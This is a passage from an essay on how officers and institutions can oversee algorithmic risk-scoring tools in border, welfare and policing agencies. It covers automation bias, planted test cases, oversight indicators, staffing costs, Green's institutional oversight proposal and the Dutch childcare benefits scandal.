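The difference in the first row was not significant. Answering first led people to catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, as the second row shows, which is calculated from the shares of errors that Kokje and colleagues report. Their first answers were right for 74 percent of the pairs the AI got wrong, but some people gave up a correct answer when they saw that the AI disagreed. For the other 26 percent, they had made the same mistake as the AI, so the program showed no disagreement and they did not look at the pair again.

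An agency that adopts this method should therefore show officers the model's output in every case and record their first answer. Kokje and colleagues also let 80 people ask for the AI's answer, which they did for about 27 percent of the pairs of faces. They let 77 people ask for a score of how similar the faces were. Neither option improved overall accuracy.

EDPS recommends **a second reviewer** for critical decisions, which it calls the "four-eyes principle". The second person can check the first one's decision, which leaves time for reflection, or both can judge the case without knowing the other's decision, which keeps the second judgement independent. The evidence that this works is weak. In laboratory searches, adding a second searcher did not help people find rare targets. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they noticed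 that each might leave the job to the other.

Airport security already uses planted test cases. Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether he or she found them. EDPS credits it with keeping screeners attentive but gives no figures. Evans and colleagues showed that radiologists can work for months without noticing planted cases, so the method can measure how people normally perform. There is less evidence that it improves performance, because the bursts of frequent targets that helped in laboratory searches also caused more false alarms.

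Planted cases are therefore useful mainly for testing whether an agency's other remedies work. None of those remedies has a strong enough record for an agency to adopt it and assume that its officers now catch the model's mistakes.

### From recommendations to indicators

The measures the EDPS proposed in 2025 cover the organisation, the system and the officer. The organisation should offer stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours, give reviewers enough time, and protect those who override the system. Training should cover what the system can't do, examples of its failures, the actions available to the reviewer, and which kind of mistake does more harm. The system's decisions should be explainable, and its screens shouldn't overload reviewers or nudge them towards "accept", which even the choice of colours can do. The officer should have expertise in the subject and fitting intentions.

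EDPS also recommends regular outside audits, brief "awareness checkpoints" such as a simulated anomaly, and ways for the people affected to report errors. It supports these recommendations largely with stories of what went wrong without them, so they are sensible precautions, but how much they help is unknown. EDPS urgently calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight performs.

Two papers from 2026 propose indicators of good review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) is about software security, but it pairs each condition for good review with an indicator that would work in most offices. The right-hand column of the table below applies these indicators to a border unit.

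| What the reviewer needs | Indicator | Warning sign at a border unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to do the task unaided | Catch rate on planted errors without the model's help | New officers do much worse than those who learned the job before the model |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue | Officers take four minutes over files that need twenty |
| Information | Missing fields in the decision records | Most records cite only the score |
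| Judgement before the output | Share of decisions with a first judgement on record; how often it disagrees | First judgements almost never differ from the model's |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time; override rate compared with the model's error rate | The catch rate falls month after month |
| Independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | The manager who bought the model appraises the reviewers |
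| Power to stop the system | Time needed to halt it in a drill | Nobody on the night shift knows whom to call |

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose a similar list. They call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is present but cannot in practice judge independently. To detect this, they would track review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers find, and how often reviewers override or escalate serious recommendations. They also want a minimum budget for review and a level of failure at which the organisation must stop using the system.

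Ghanem adds a way to measure whether reviewers tend to miss the same things as the model:

ratio = share of all outputs that are wrong and get past the reviewer / (share of outputs that are wrong × share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses)

Suppose a welfare model is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and officers miss 30 percent of the errors planted by a colleague. If they missed the model's own errors equally often, 3 percent of all cases would be errors that got through. If the real figure is 6 percent, officers miss the model's own errors twice as often as planted ones. Perhaps the same odd income pattern causes both the model and the officers to err, or perhaps the model's score has influenced the officers. Either way, an agency that tested its officers only on planted errors would overestimate how well they catch the model's errors. The test cases should include mistakes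 the model has actually made.

Both papers are proposals, and neither shows that offices scoring well on these indicators prevent more harm. The catch rate on planted errors is the most useful indicator because it directly measures whether officers catch errors. An office can score very well on review time and complete records even if its officers wait twenty minutes and then click "confirm".

### A design for one screening unit

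The border example can show what such a unit would cost. All the figures are illustrative. As in the earlier case of weak review, the model produces about 12,500 false alerts and 64 correct ones a year, and officers must dismiss at least 40 percent of the false alerts to stay within the agency's limit, though the agency aims for 60 percent.

**Caseload.** Eight officers each review ten files a day, with 30 minutes for each file. Over 200 working days, each officer reviews 2,000 files in 1,000 hours. Each spends another 100 hours a year on training and on practising without the model, and the remaining 500 questioning and searching travellers in the arrivals hall. Working in the hall maintains the skills they need to judge files and gives them a break from desk work.

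The officer first sees the booking, the travel history and the database results, but not the model's score. After about 20 minutes, the officer records a decision and the fact that settled it. The program then shows whether the model flagged the traveller and what raised the score. The officer has ten more minutes to change the decision in either direction. To change it, they must name a fact that they had overlooked or misjudged. A high score doesn't count as such a fact.

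Hiding the score would achieve little if every file in the queue were an alert. The unit therefore mixes in 2,400 files of randomly chosen travellers whom the model didn't flag, though it would need a legal basis to do so. Officers can still guess that a file is probably an alert, because about 85 percent of them are, but they don't know its score or the reasons for it. The extra files also give the unit a small chance of noticing couriers whom the model missed.

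**Test cases.** Each year, an analyst plants 800 old alerts that proved false and 200 that proved correct, with names and dates changed. The unit refers only about 60 couriers a year, so the analyst will have to reuse some cases or borrow them from other agencies. Each test needs matching entries in a copy of the databases, or an officer who looks up the traveller will find no record. If an officer refers a test case, the program stops the referral before it reaches the airport. The officer then learns the right answer. One test in five involves a real courier, so this feedback is less likely than feedback on live alerts to teach officers that alerts are always false.

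The tests raise the share of couriers in the files only from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 60. Couriers are still so rare that officers will probably miss some, as the radiologists missed cancers in their normal work.

**Suspension.** Every quarter, the agency counts how many of the 200 planted false alerts the officers dismissed, and it suspends the tool if they dismissed fewer than 94 (47 percent). The threshold is above 40 percent because a unit whose true rate is only 40 percent can score higher by chance. Such a unit would reach 94 about three times in 100, and a unit with a true rate of 60 percent would almost never fall below 94.

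Officers could pass this test by dismissing every alert, so the agency also suspends the tool if they dismiss more than ten of the quarter's 50 planted correct alerts. During a suspension, the agency selects travellers by hand and at random, as it did before it had the model. The agency restores the tool when the officers pass a new set of tests.

Each officer gets only about 25 planted false alerts a quarter, too few to judge any one officer fairly. The agency should use individual results to decide who needs help, and base the suspension on the whole unit's results.

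Before the launch, experienced officers should review 200 old false alerts with no time limit. If even they recognise only 45 percent as false, the files don't contain enough evidence for officers to catch 60 percent. The agency then needs better data or fewer alerts, since pressing officers harder would only make them guess.

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Reviewing about 12,600 alerts | 6,300 |
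| Reviewing 2,400 files without an alert | 1,200 |
| Reviewing 1,000 test cases | 500 |
| Training and unaided practice | 800 |
| One analyst to prepare the tests and study the results | 1,600 |
| Total | 10,400 |

At 1,600 hours per post, the unit needs 6.5 posts. If a post costs €80,000 a year, the total is €520,000, or about €41 per alert. The design has no second reviewer for luggage searches, because the evidence that one helps is weak and the same money can give the first reviewer more time. For an arrest, where a mistake does far more harm, a separate second judgement would still be a reasonable precaution.

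### Who would pay?

An officer who spent two minutes on each alert could get through all 12,600 in 420 hours, at a cost of about €21,000. The agency would save almost half a million euros a year compared with the design above, and it could still state in its annual report that a human reviews every alert.

Extra searches offset part of that saving. If the hurried officer dismisses only 10 percent of the false alerts, colleagues at the airport will search 11,250 innocent people instead of 5,000. If each search takes two officers half an hour, the 6,250 extra searches use up about four posts. But these posts may belong to a different department, so the screening unit would pay for careful review while the airport benefited. The travellers, who would benefit most, have no say in either budget.

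Spatola observes that agencies often buy such tools to save time and reduce workload, and warns that they may then measure speed and productivity while officers' vigilance declines. A manager who promised that a model would replace six posts will struggle to ask for six and a half to check it. The finance ministry could address this by approving the model and its reviewers together, as a single running cost. The AI Act's duty to support reviewers won't resolve the problem, because it sets no staffing level.

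Agencies have another reason to refuse the tests. If an agency plants false alerts and finds that its officers catch 30 percent of them, it has to switch off a tool it has paid for, and a traveller's lawyer may ask for the figures. If it never runs the test, it can say that it has no evidence of poor review, so few agencies are likely to volunteer.

An agency that can't get the money could still choose a caseload its staff can handle. With only two officers reviewing for 1,000 hours each, the unit could spend 30 minutes on each of 4,000 files. If 1,000 of these were test cases, it would have to raise the threshold until the model produced no more than 3,000 alerts, or fewer if it also mixed in files of travellers the model hadn't flagged. More couriers would get through, and the agency would have to tell its minister that.

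## Should institutions do the overseeing instead of individual officers?

Few agencies will test their officers honestly unless a body such as a parliament, a regulator, an outside auditor or a city council makes them. Institutional oversight means these bodies control whether and how an agency uses a model, whereas a reviewing officer judges the model's output about one person.

Green wants governments to make institutional oversight their main safeguard. He doesn't propose removing individual officers, but he thinks the policies that depend on them have two serious flaws.

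### Why Green thinks the policies fail

Green argues that people can't reliably meet the requirements of any of the three kinds of policy he surveyed. Laws against solely automated decisions encourage rubber-stamping, officials with discretion tend to override the model in the wrong cases, and "meaningful" review relies on powers and explanations that seldom improve decisions. People who can request a review afterwards must know about this right and have the means to use it, and the decision may already have harmed them by then. A score can also change what officials pay attention to. In experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score.

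The call screeners in Allegheny County are an exception, but Green's practical conclusion still holds. An agency shouldn't assume its reviewers are as good as those screeners until it has tested them.

The other flaw is that a promise of human review makes a bad tool look safe. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, worried about errors and biases in COMPAS, the reoffending score, but it relied on judges' discretion to deal with them, and the tool stayed in use with the same errors. The court said the score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and it upheld the sentence in that case because the trial court would have imposed the same one anyway. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

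Agencies can also claim the benefits of an algorithm while leaving responsibility for its errors with the officers who use it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of the algorithm it uses to sort job seekers, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion". After the wrongful arrest that Detroit later settled, the city's police chief told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The police disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, but the chief and the companies that sold the system had made the decisions that gave the detective access to it.

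These examples don't show how many agencies would have dropped a tool if they couldn't have promised human review. But Green also makes an argument that doesn't depend on reviewers being bad at their job. Some critics of face recognition object to the surveillance itself, and would object even if every match were right. Perfect reviewers wouldn't resolve that objection, and would probably make people less likely to consider it.

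### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the shifting of blame after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it disconnected, and the plane's computers stopped preventing the pilots from stalling it. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. A colleague tried to correct this, but neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated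 its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

The official French report listed several causes, including the pilots' training and the feedback they got from the system. American news coverage focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". It mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

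Elish doesn't claim that the pilots did well, since they had enough time to recover from the stall and doing so is a basic skill. But two of them had spent most of their flying hours watching an automated system. The rules for certifying autopilots also made it hard to blame anything other than the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the failure is counted as the pilot's. An agency that tests its model alone, and never together with an officer, exposes its officers to blame in the same way.

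Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She studies public opinion, mostly American, rather than legal liability. Still, the contrast with accidents blamed on operators suggests that an agency should finish its investigation before its managers tell journalists whose fault it was.

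### Making the agency justify the model

Green proposes instead that before an agency uses a model for important decisions, it must write a report justifying the model, and the public or its elected representatives must then approve the report.

The report first has to show that a model should be used for this kind of decision at all. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the model is, and Green cites police face recognition as one that many scholars and communities would rule out. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the model is. Trustworthy here means that independent readers can inspect the code and the training data, and that rigorous tests have shown the model to be accurate and fair at this particular task. The more serious a mistake would be, the more testing the model needs.

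| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy model** | Mainly or only people, with the model only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy model** | Mainly or only the model | Mainly or only people, with the model only where research shows a benefit |

The discretion a task needs ranges from very little, as in comparing a claimant's declared income with her payslips, to a great deal, as in deciding whether to take a child from its parents.

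If people will use the model to make decisions, the agency must also show that they decide better with it than alone. Green would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, because these are quick and can't hurt anyone, and then test the officials who will use the model. The screening unit's trial with 200 old false alerts, described earlier, would fit in this second stage. After launch, the agency would keep recording overrides and check them for racial differences.

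No law in Green's survey required such tests in advance. While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for them, but the final Act doesn't set a level that reviewers must reach. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that provide a system, which leaves it poorly equipped to address automation bias caused by design and context. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides whether an officer gets two minutes or thirty, and Green's report would come from the agency.

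For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments that want to use surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses, effects and governance. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and then accepts or rejects the proposal. National agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations. Under that procedure, an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and must explain how it responded to them, and courts often check whether it did.

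Institutional oversight would also change who gets the blame. Under Green's proposal, managers who adopted a model without evidence that their officers could oversee it couldn't punish those officers for failing. Officers would still be answerable, but less so when their job was impossible.

### Auditors, regulators and colleagues

Green's proposal concentrates on the moment before a model goes into use. Other writers have thought more about who watches it afterwards.

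The legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and argues that institutions should be designed with this in mind. Democracies already do this by holding elections, dividing powers and letting people sue the government. Citizens can trust the result because it doesn't depend on trusting the office-holders. Laux calls this institutionalised distrust. He distinguishes overseers who help make a decision, such as a judge with a risk score, from those who can only correct it later, such as an auditor or an appeal body. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) develops this distinction further.

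Laux would require agencies to justify their oversight with evidence and publish the results. Auditors would rotate, so they would have less reason to please a client who might rehire them. Several bodies would check one another, and people could appeal or go to court. He admits that these principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who rotates out after three years takes away what they have learned about the system.

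He also favours decisions by groups, and thinks the AI Act's two reviewers for biometric matches are too few to pool their judgement. Whether a third would help depends on the voting rule. In the earlier example, each reviewer rejected 60 percent of false matches, and 16 percent got through when two reviewers both had to confirm. If three reviewers decide by majority, 35 percent get through. But if each reviewer also confirms 90 percent of correct matches, two who must agree lose 19 percent of those, while a majority of three loses 3 percent. A police force that mainly wants to avoid stopping innocent people should therefore keep two reviewers who must both confirm.

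Vavoula (2024), in *Algorithmic Accountability Through the “Human over the Loop”*, looks at regulators who supervise whole systems, specifically the EU's databases on foreign travellers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the central systems and the EU agencies, and national data protection authorities supervise the border, visa and police offices that use them. These regulators can investigate and order corrections, and they must audit most of these databases at least every three or four years.

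Vavoula doubts that this is enough. The authorities lack money and staff, and they use most of what they have to enforce the GDPR. The databases keep logs of who looked up what, but she expects the logs to contain billions of entries, and supervisors can only use them to find mistakes that have already happened. Supervisors may not know where the models are. Frontex has insisted that the ETIAS screening rules are "filtering queries" and not algorithms, although the regulation uses the word algorithm. One planned component, a store of anonymous statistics that could help design the risk profiles, may escape supervision until the end of 2030, because data protection law doesn't cover anonymous data and the AI Act won't apply to the store before then.

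She wants permanent specialist staff to supervise continuously and to visit border posts and visa offices. They could pick a few travellers and follow their data through every system, which is more manageable than reading the logs. She also suggests reserving part of the databases' budget for this work.

Separate fundamental-rights boards will advise on the screening rules for ETIAS and for visas. Their members come from Frontex, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the data protection authorities. They can recommend changes before a rule causes harm, which an auditor usually can't. But they can only read audits others have carried out. The European Parliament had asked for an ethics board, but negotiations weakened the provision.

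In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) focuses more on relationships than on formal powers. She argues that professional expertise develops between people, so good oversight depends on how officers get on with one another, with the developers and with the people they decide about. An officer who has a precise-looking score may stop asking colleagues. Officers who work closely with developers can help repair data and can explain what a number means in practice. She doesn't test whether offices with better relationships catch more errors, but her argument fits the Allegheny case, where screeners heard from callers and discussed cases with supervisors.

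### What would they have caught in the Dutch benefits scandal?

The Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they contained mistakes, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. One of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Amnesty's researchers concluded that this input gave applicants without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government. Most of the accused came from low-income families, and the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

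Amnesty's Merel Koning described the algorithm as one part of "a disgraceful process", so better control of the model wouldn't have prevented every false accusation. But each of the four designs might have exposed the citizenship question.

| Design | Who checks | What they can do | What they could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The agency, then the public or its representatives | Refuse the model before anyone uses it | The citizenship question, if the report listed the inputs |
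| Laux | Rotating auditors, appeal bodies, courts | Audit the model, overturn decisions | Higher scores for foreigners; many successful appeals from the same groups |
| Vavoula | Data protection authorities | Inspect data and criteria, order corrections | The citizenship question and its effect, perhaps years after the launch |
| Banks | Officers, developers, affected parents | Compare experiences, repair data and design | The same kinds of family turning up again and again |

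This should have been an easy case, because anyone reading the list of inputs could have seen the problem without statistics. If the developers had used postcodes instead, a member of parliament reading the list might have seen nothing wrong. An auditor would then have had to compare how often the model flagged honest applicants from different groups.

People can also notice the question without removing it. The model's builders knew that it used citizenship. A parliament determined to stop benefit fraud might have read Green's report and approved the model anyway, and Banks's officers could have complained for years to managers who didn't want to listen. Vavoula's regulators and Laux's courts, however, can force an agency to change.

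### Would institutions do any better?

Green asks for evidence that officers can oversee models, but he offers little evidence that institutions can, so institutional oversight does not yet meet his own standard. He describes the Cambridge ordinance without saying how many proposals the council has turned down, and he accepts that getting the public properly involved is still an open problem.

Institutions often lack expertise. Few councillors can read a validation study, and the regulators Vavoula discusses are short of specialists. But an institution needs its experts only a few times for each model, while an agency needs a competent officer for every alert. The institution also has weeks to think, while an officer may have to decide as a traveller waits. Much of the institution's work is counting, such as how many honest people in each group the model flagged.

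Independence is harder to get. After Britain's welfare department found disparities in its own fraud models, Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly that the department was "hiding behind a wall of secrecy". An agency that assesses itself can find a problem, decide it is acceptable and keep the details from anyone who might disagree. Green's rule that nobody may use the model until the report is public would help. So would Laux's rotating auditors, if somebody other than the agency picks them.

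Approval can also become a formality, and a council's approval rate is as poor a measure of this as an officer's override rate. A legislature could reduce this risk by having each approval expire after two years. To renew it, the agency would have to report its actual catch rate and false-positive rates, which councillors could compare with what it had promised. Refusing would also be less embarrassing if refusal were the default, as Green intends, and the agency had to justify approval.

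Audits of a model's overall results come too late to spare someone wrongly flagged today from an investigation. If a model wrongly flags 2,000 honest claimants a year and auditors come every three years, 6,000 people may have been investigated before anyone finds the fault. But once auditors find it, the agency can search its records for everyone affected, including people who never complained and whom no officer would have helped.

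The Dutch experience shows that such repair can be slow and inexact, and it costs much more than catching a false accusation before the letter goes out. The government's progress report to parliament for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), records that officials had finished nearly all the individual assessments but were still settling claims for additional damages. NL Times (2026), in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated*, relays a report by the newspaper NRC, based on seven insiders and internal emails and memos, that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims. If NRC is right, the ministry had trouble telling victims from non-victims even years later, and the number of people compensated is a poor guide to the number harmed.

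Someone still has to look at individual cases and hear appeals, because a claimant can't explain a one-off payment to an audit committee. Green's proposal leaves room for this, since he rejects simply removing human oversight, but his table does allow decisions made almost entirely by a model. An appeal officer has a better chance of catching a mistake than someone who checks every alert, because there are fewer cases and the claimant has a reason to bring evidence the model never had. But many people won't appeal, as Green himself points out. An office could address the most serious cases by hearing the claimant before it stops a benefit, whether or not she asks.

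Gaube and colleagues treat officers and institutions as layers of one arrangement, and each layer depends on the others. Auditors can't calculate a catch rate unless officers record their decisions, and an officer who keeps seeing the same false alert needs someone with the power to change the model. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. An institution would put officers in that position if it audited them but couldn't change their caseload.

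### When nobody can check it

Neither individual officers nor institutions can meaningfully oversee some models. If developers trained a model on eleven past cases to predict which visa applicants will commit a terrorist attack, an officer couldn't confirm its prediction, because it concerns the future. An auditor could count how many people the model flags in each group, but couldn't find out whether it identifies attackers better than chance, because there are too few attackers to test it on. More reviewers or another committee wouldn't provide the missing evidence.

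The agency should then not use the model. Green reaches the same conclusion about any untrustworthy model when the decision needs a lot of discretion. Several American jurisdictions have gone further and banned or paused police use of face recognition or predictive policing. After the Dutch scandal, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva called for a narrower ban in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. It would cover using nationality, ethnicity or stand-ins for them to score people as possible suspects. A later Amnesty report, announced by Amnesty International USA, gives officials, lawyers and judges arguments for contesting risk profiling more generally.

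An agency can often estimate what it loses by not using a model. Suppose a welfare office can examine 5,000 of its 100,000 claims, and 2 percent of all claims contain a serious error. If it picks claims at random, it finds about 100 errors and troubles 4,900 people whose claims have no serious error. If a model raises the success rate to 6 percent, the office finds 300 errors and troubles 4,700 such people.

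The model therefore finds three times as many errors as random selection but selects only 200 fewer honest claimants, and it may spread the burden very differently. If a third of honest claimants belong to one minority, random selection will pick about 1,630 of them. If two thirds of the honest claimants the model selects belong to that minority, it will pick about 3,130. Random selection also needs no explanation, can't learn a proxy and gives the office an unbiased estimate of how common errors are.

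Officers who choose cases by hand are a worse substitute because their choices are harder to test for discrimination. Green notes that an agency that rejects a model doesn't have to carry on as before. The welfare office could spend the money on clearer forms, which might prevent some of the errors it wanted the model to find.
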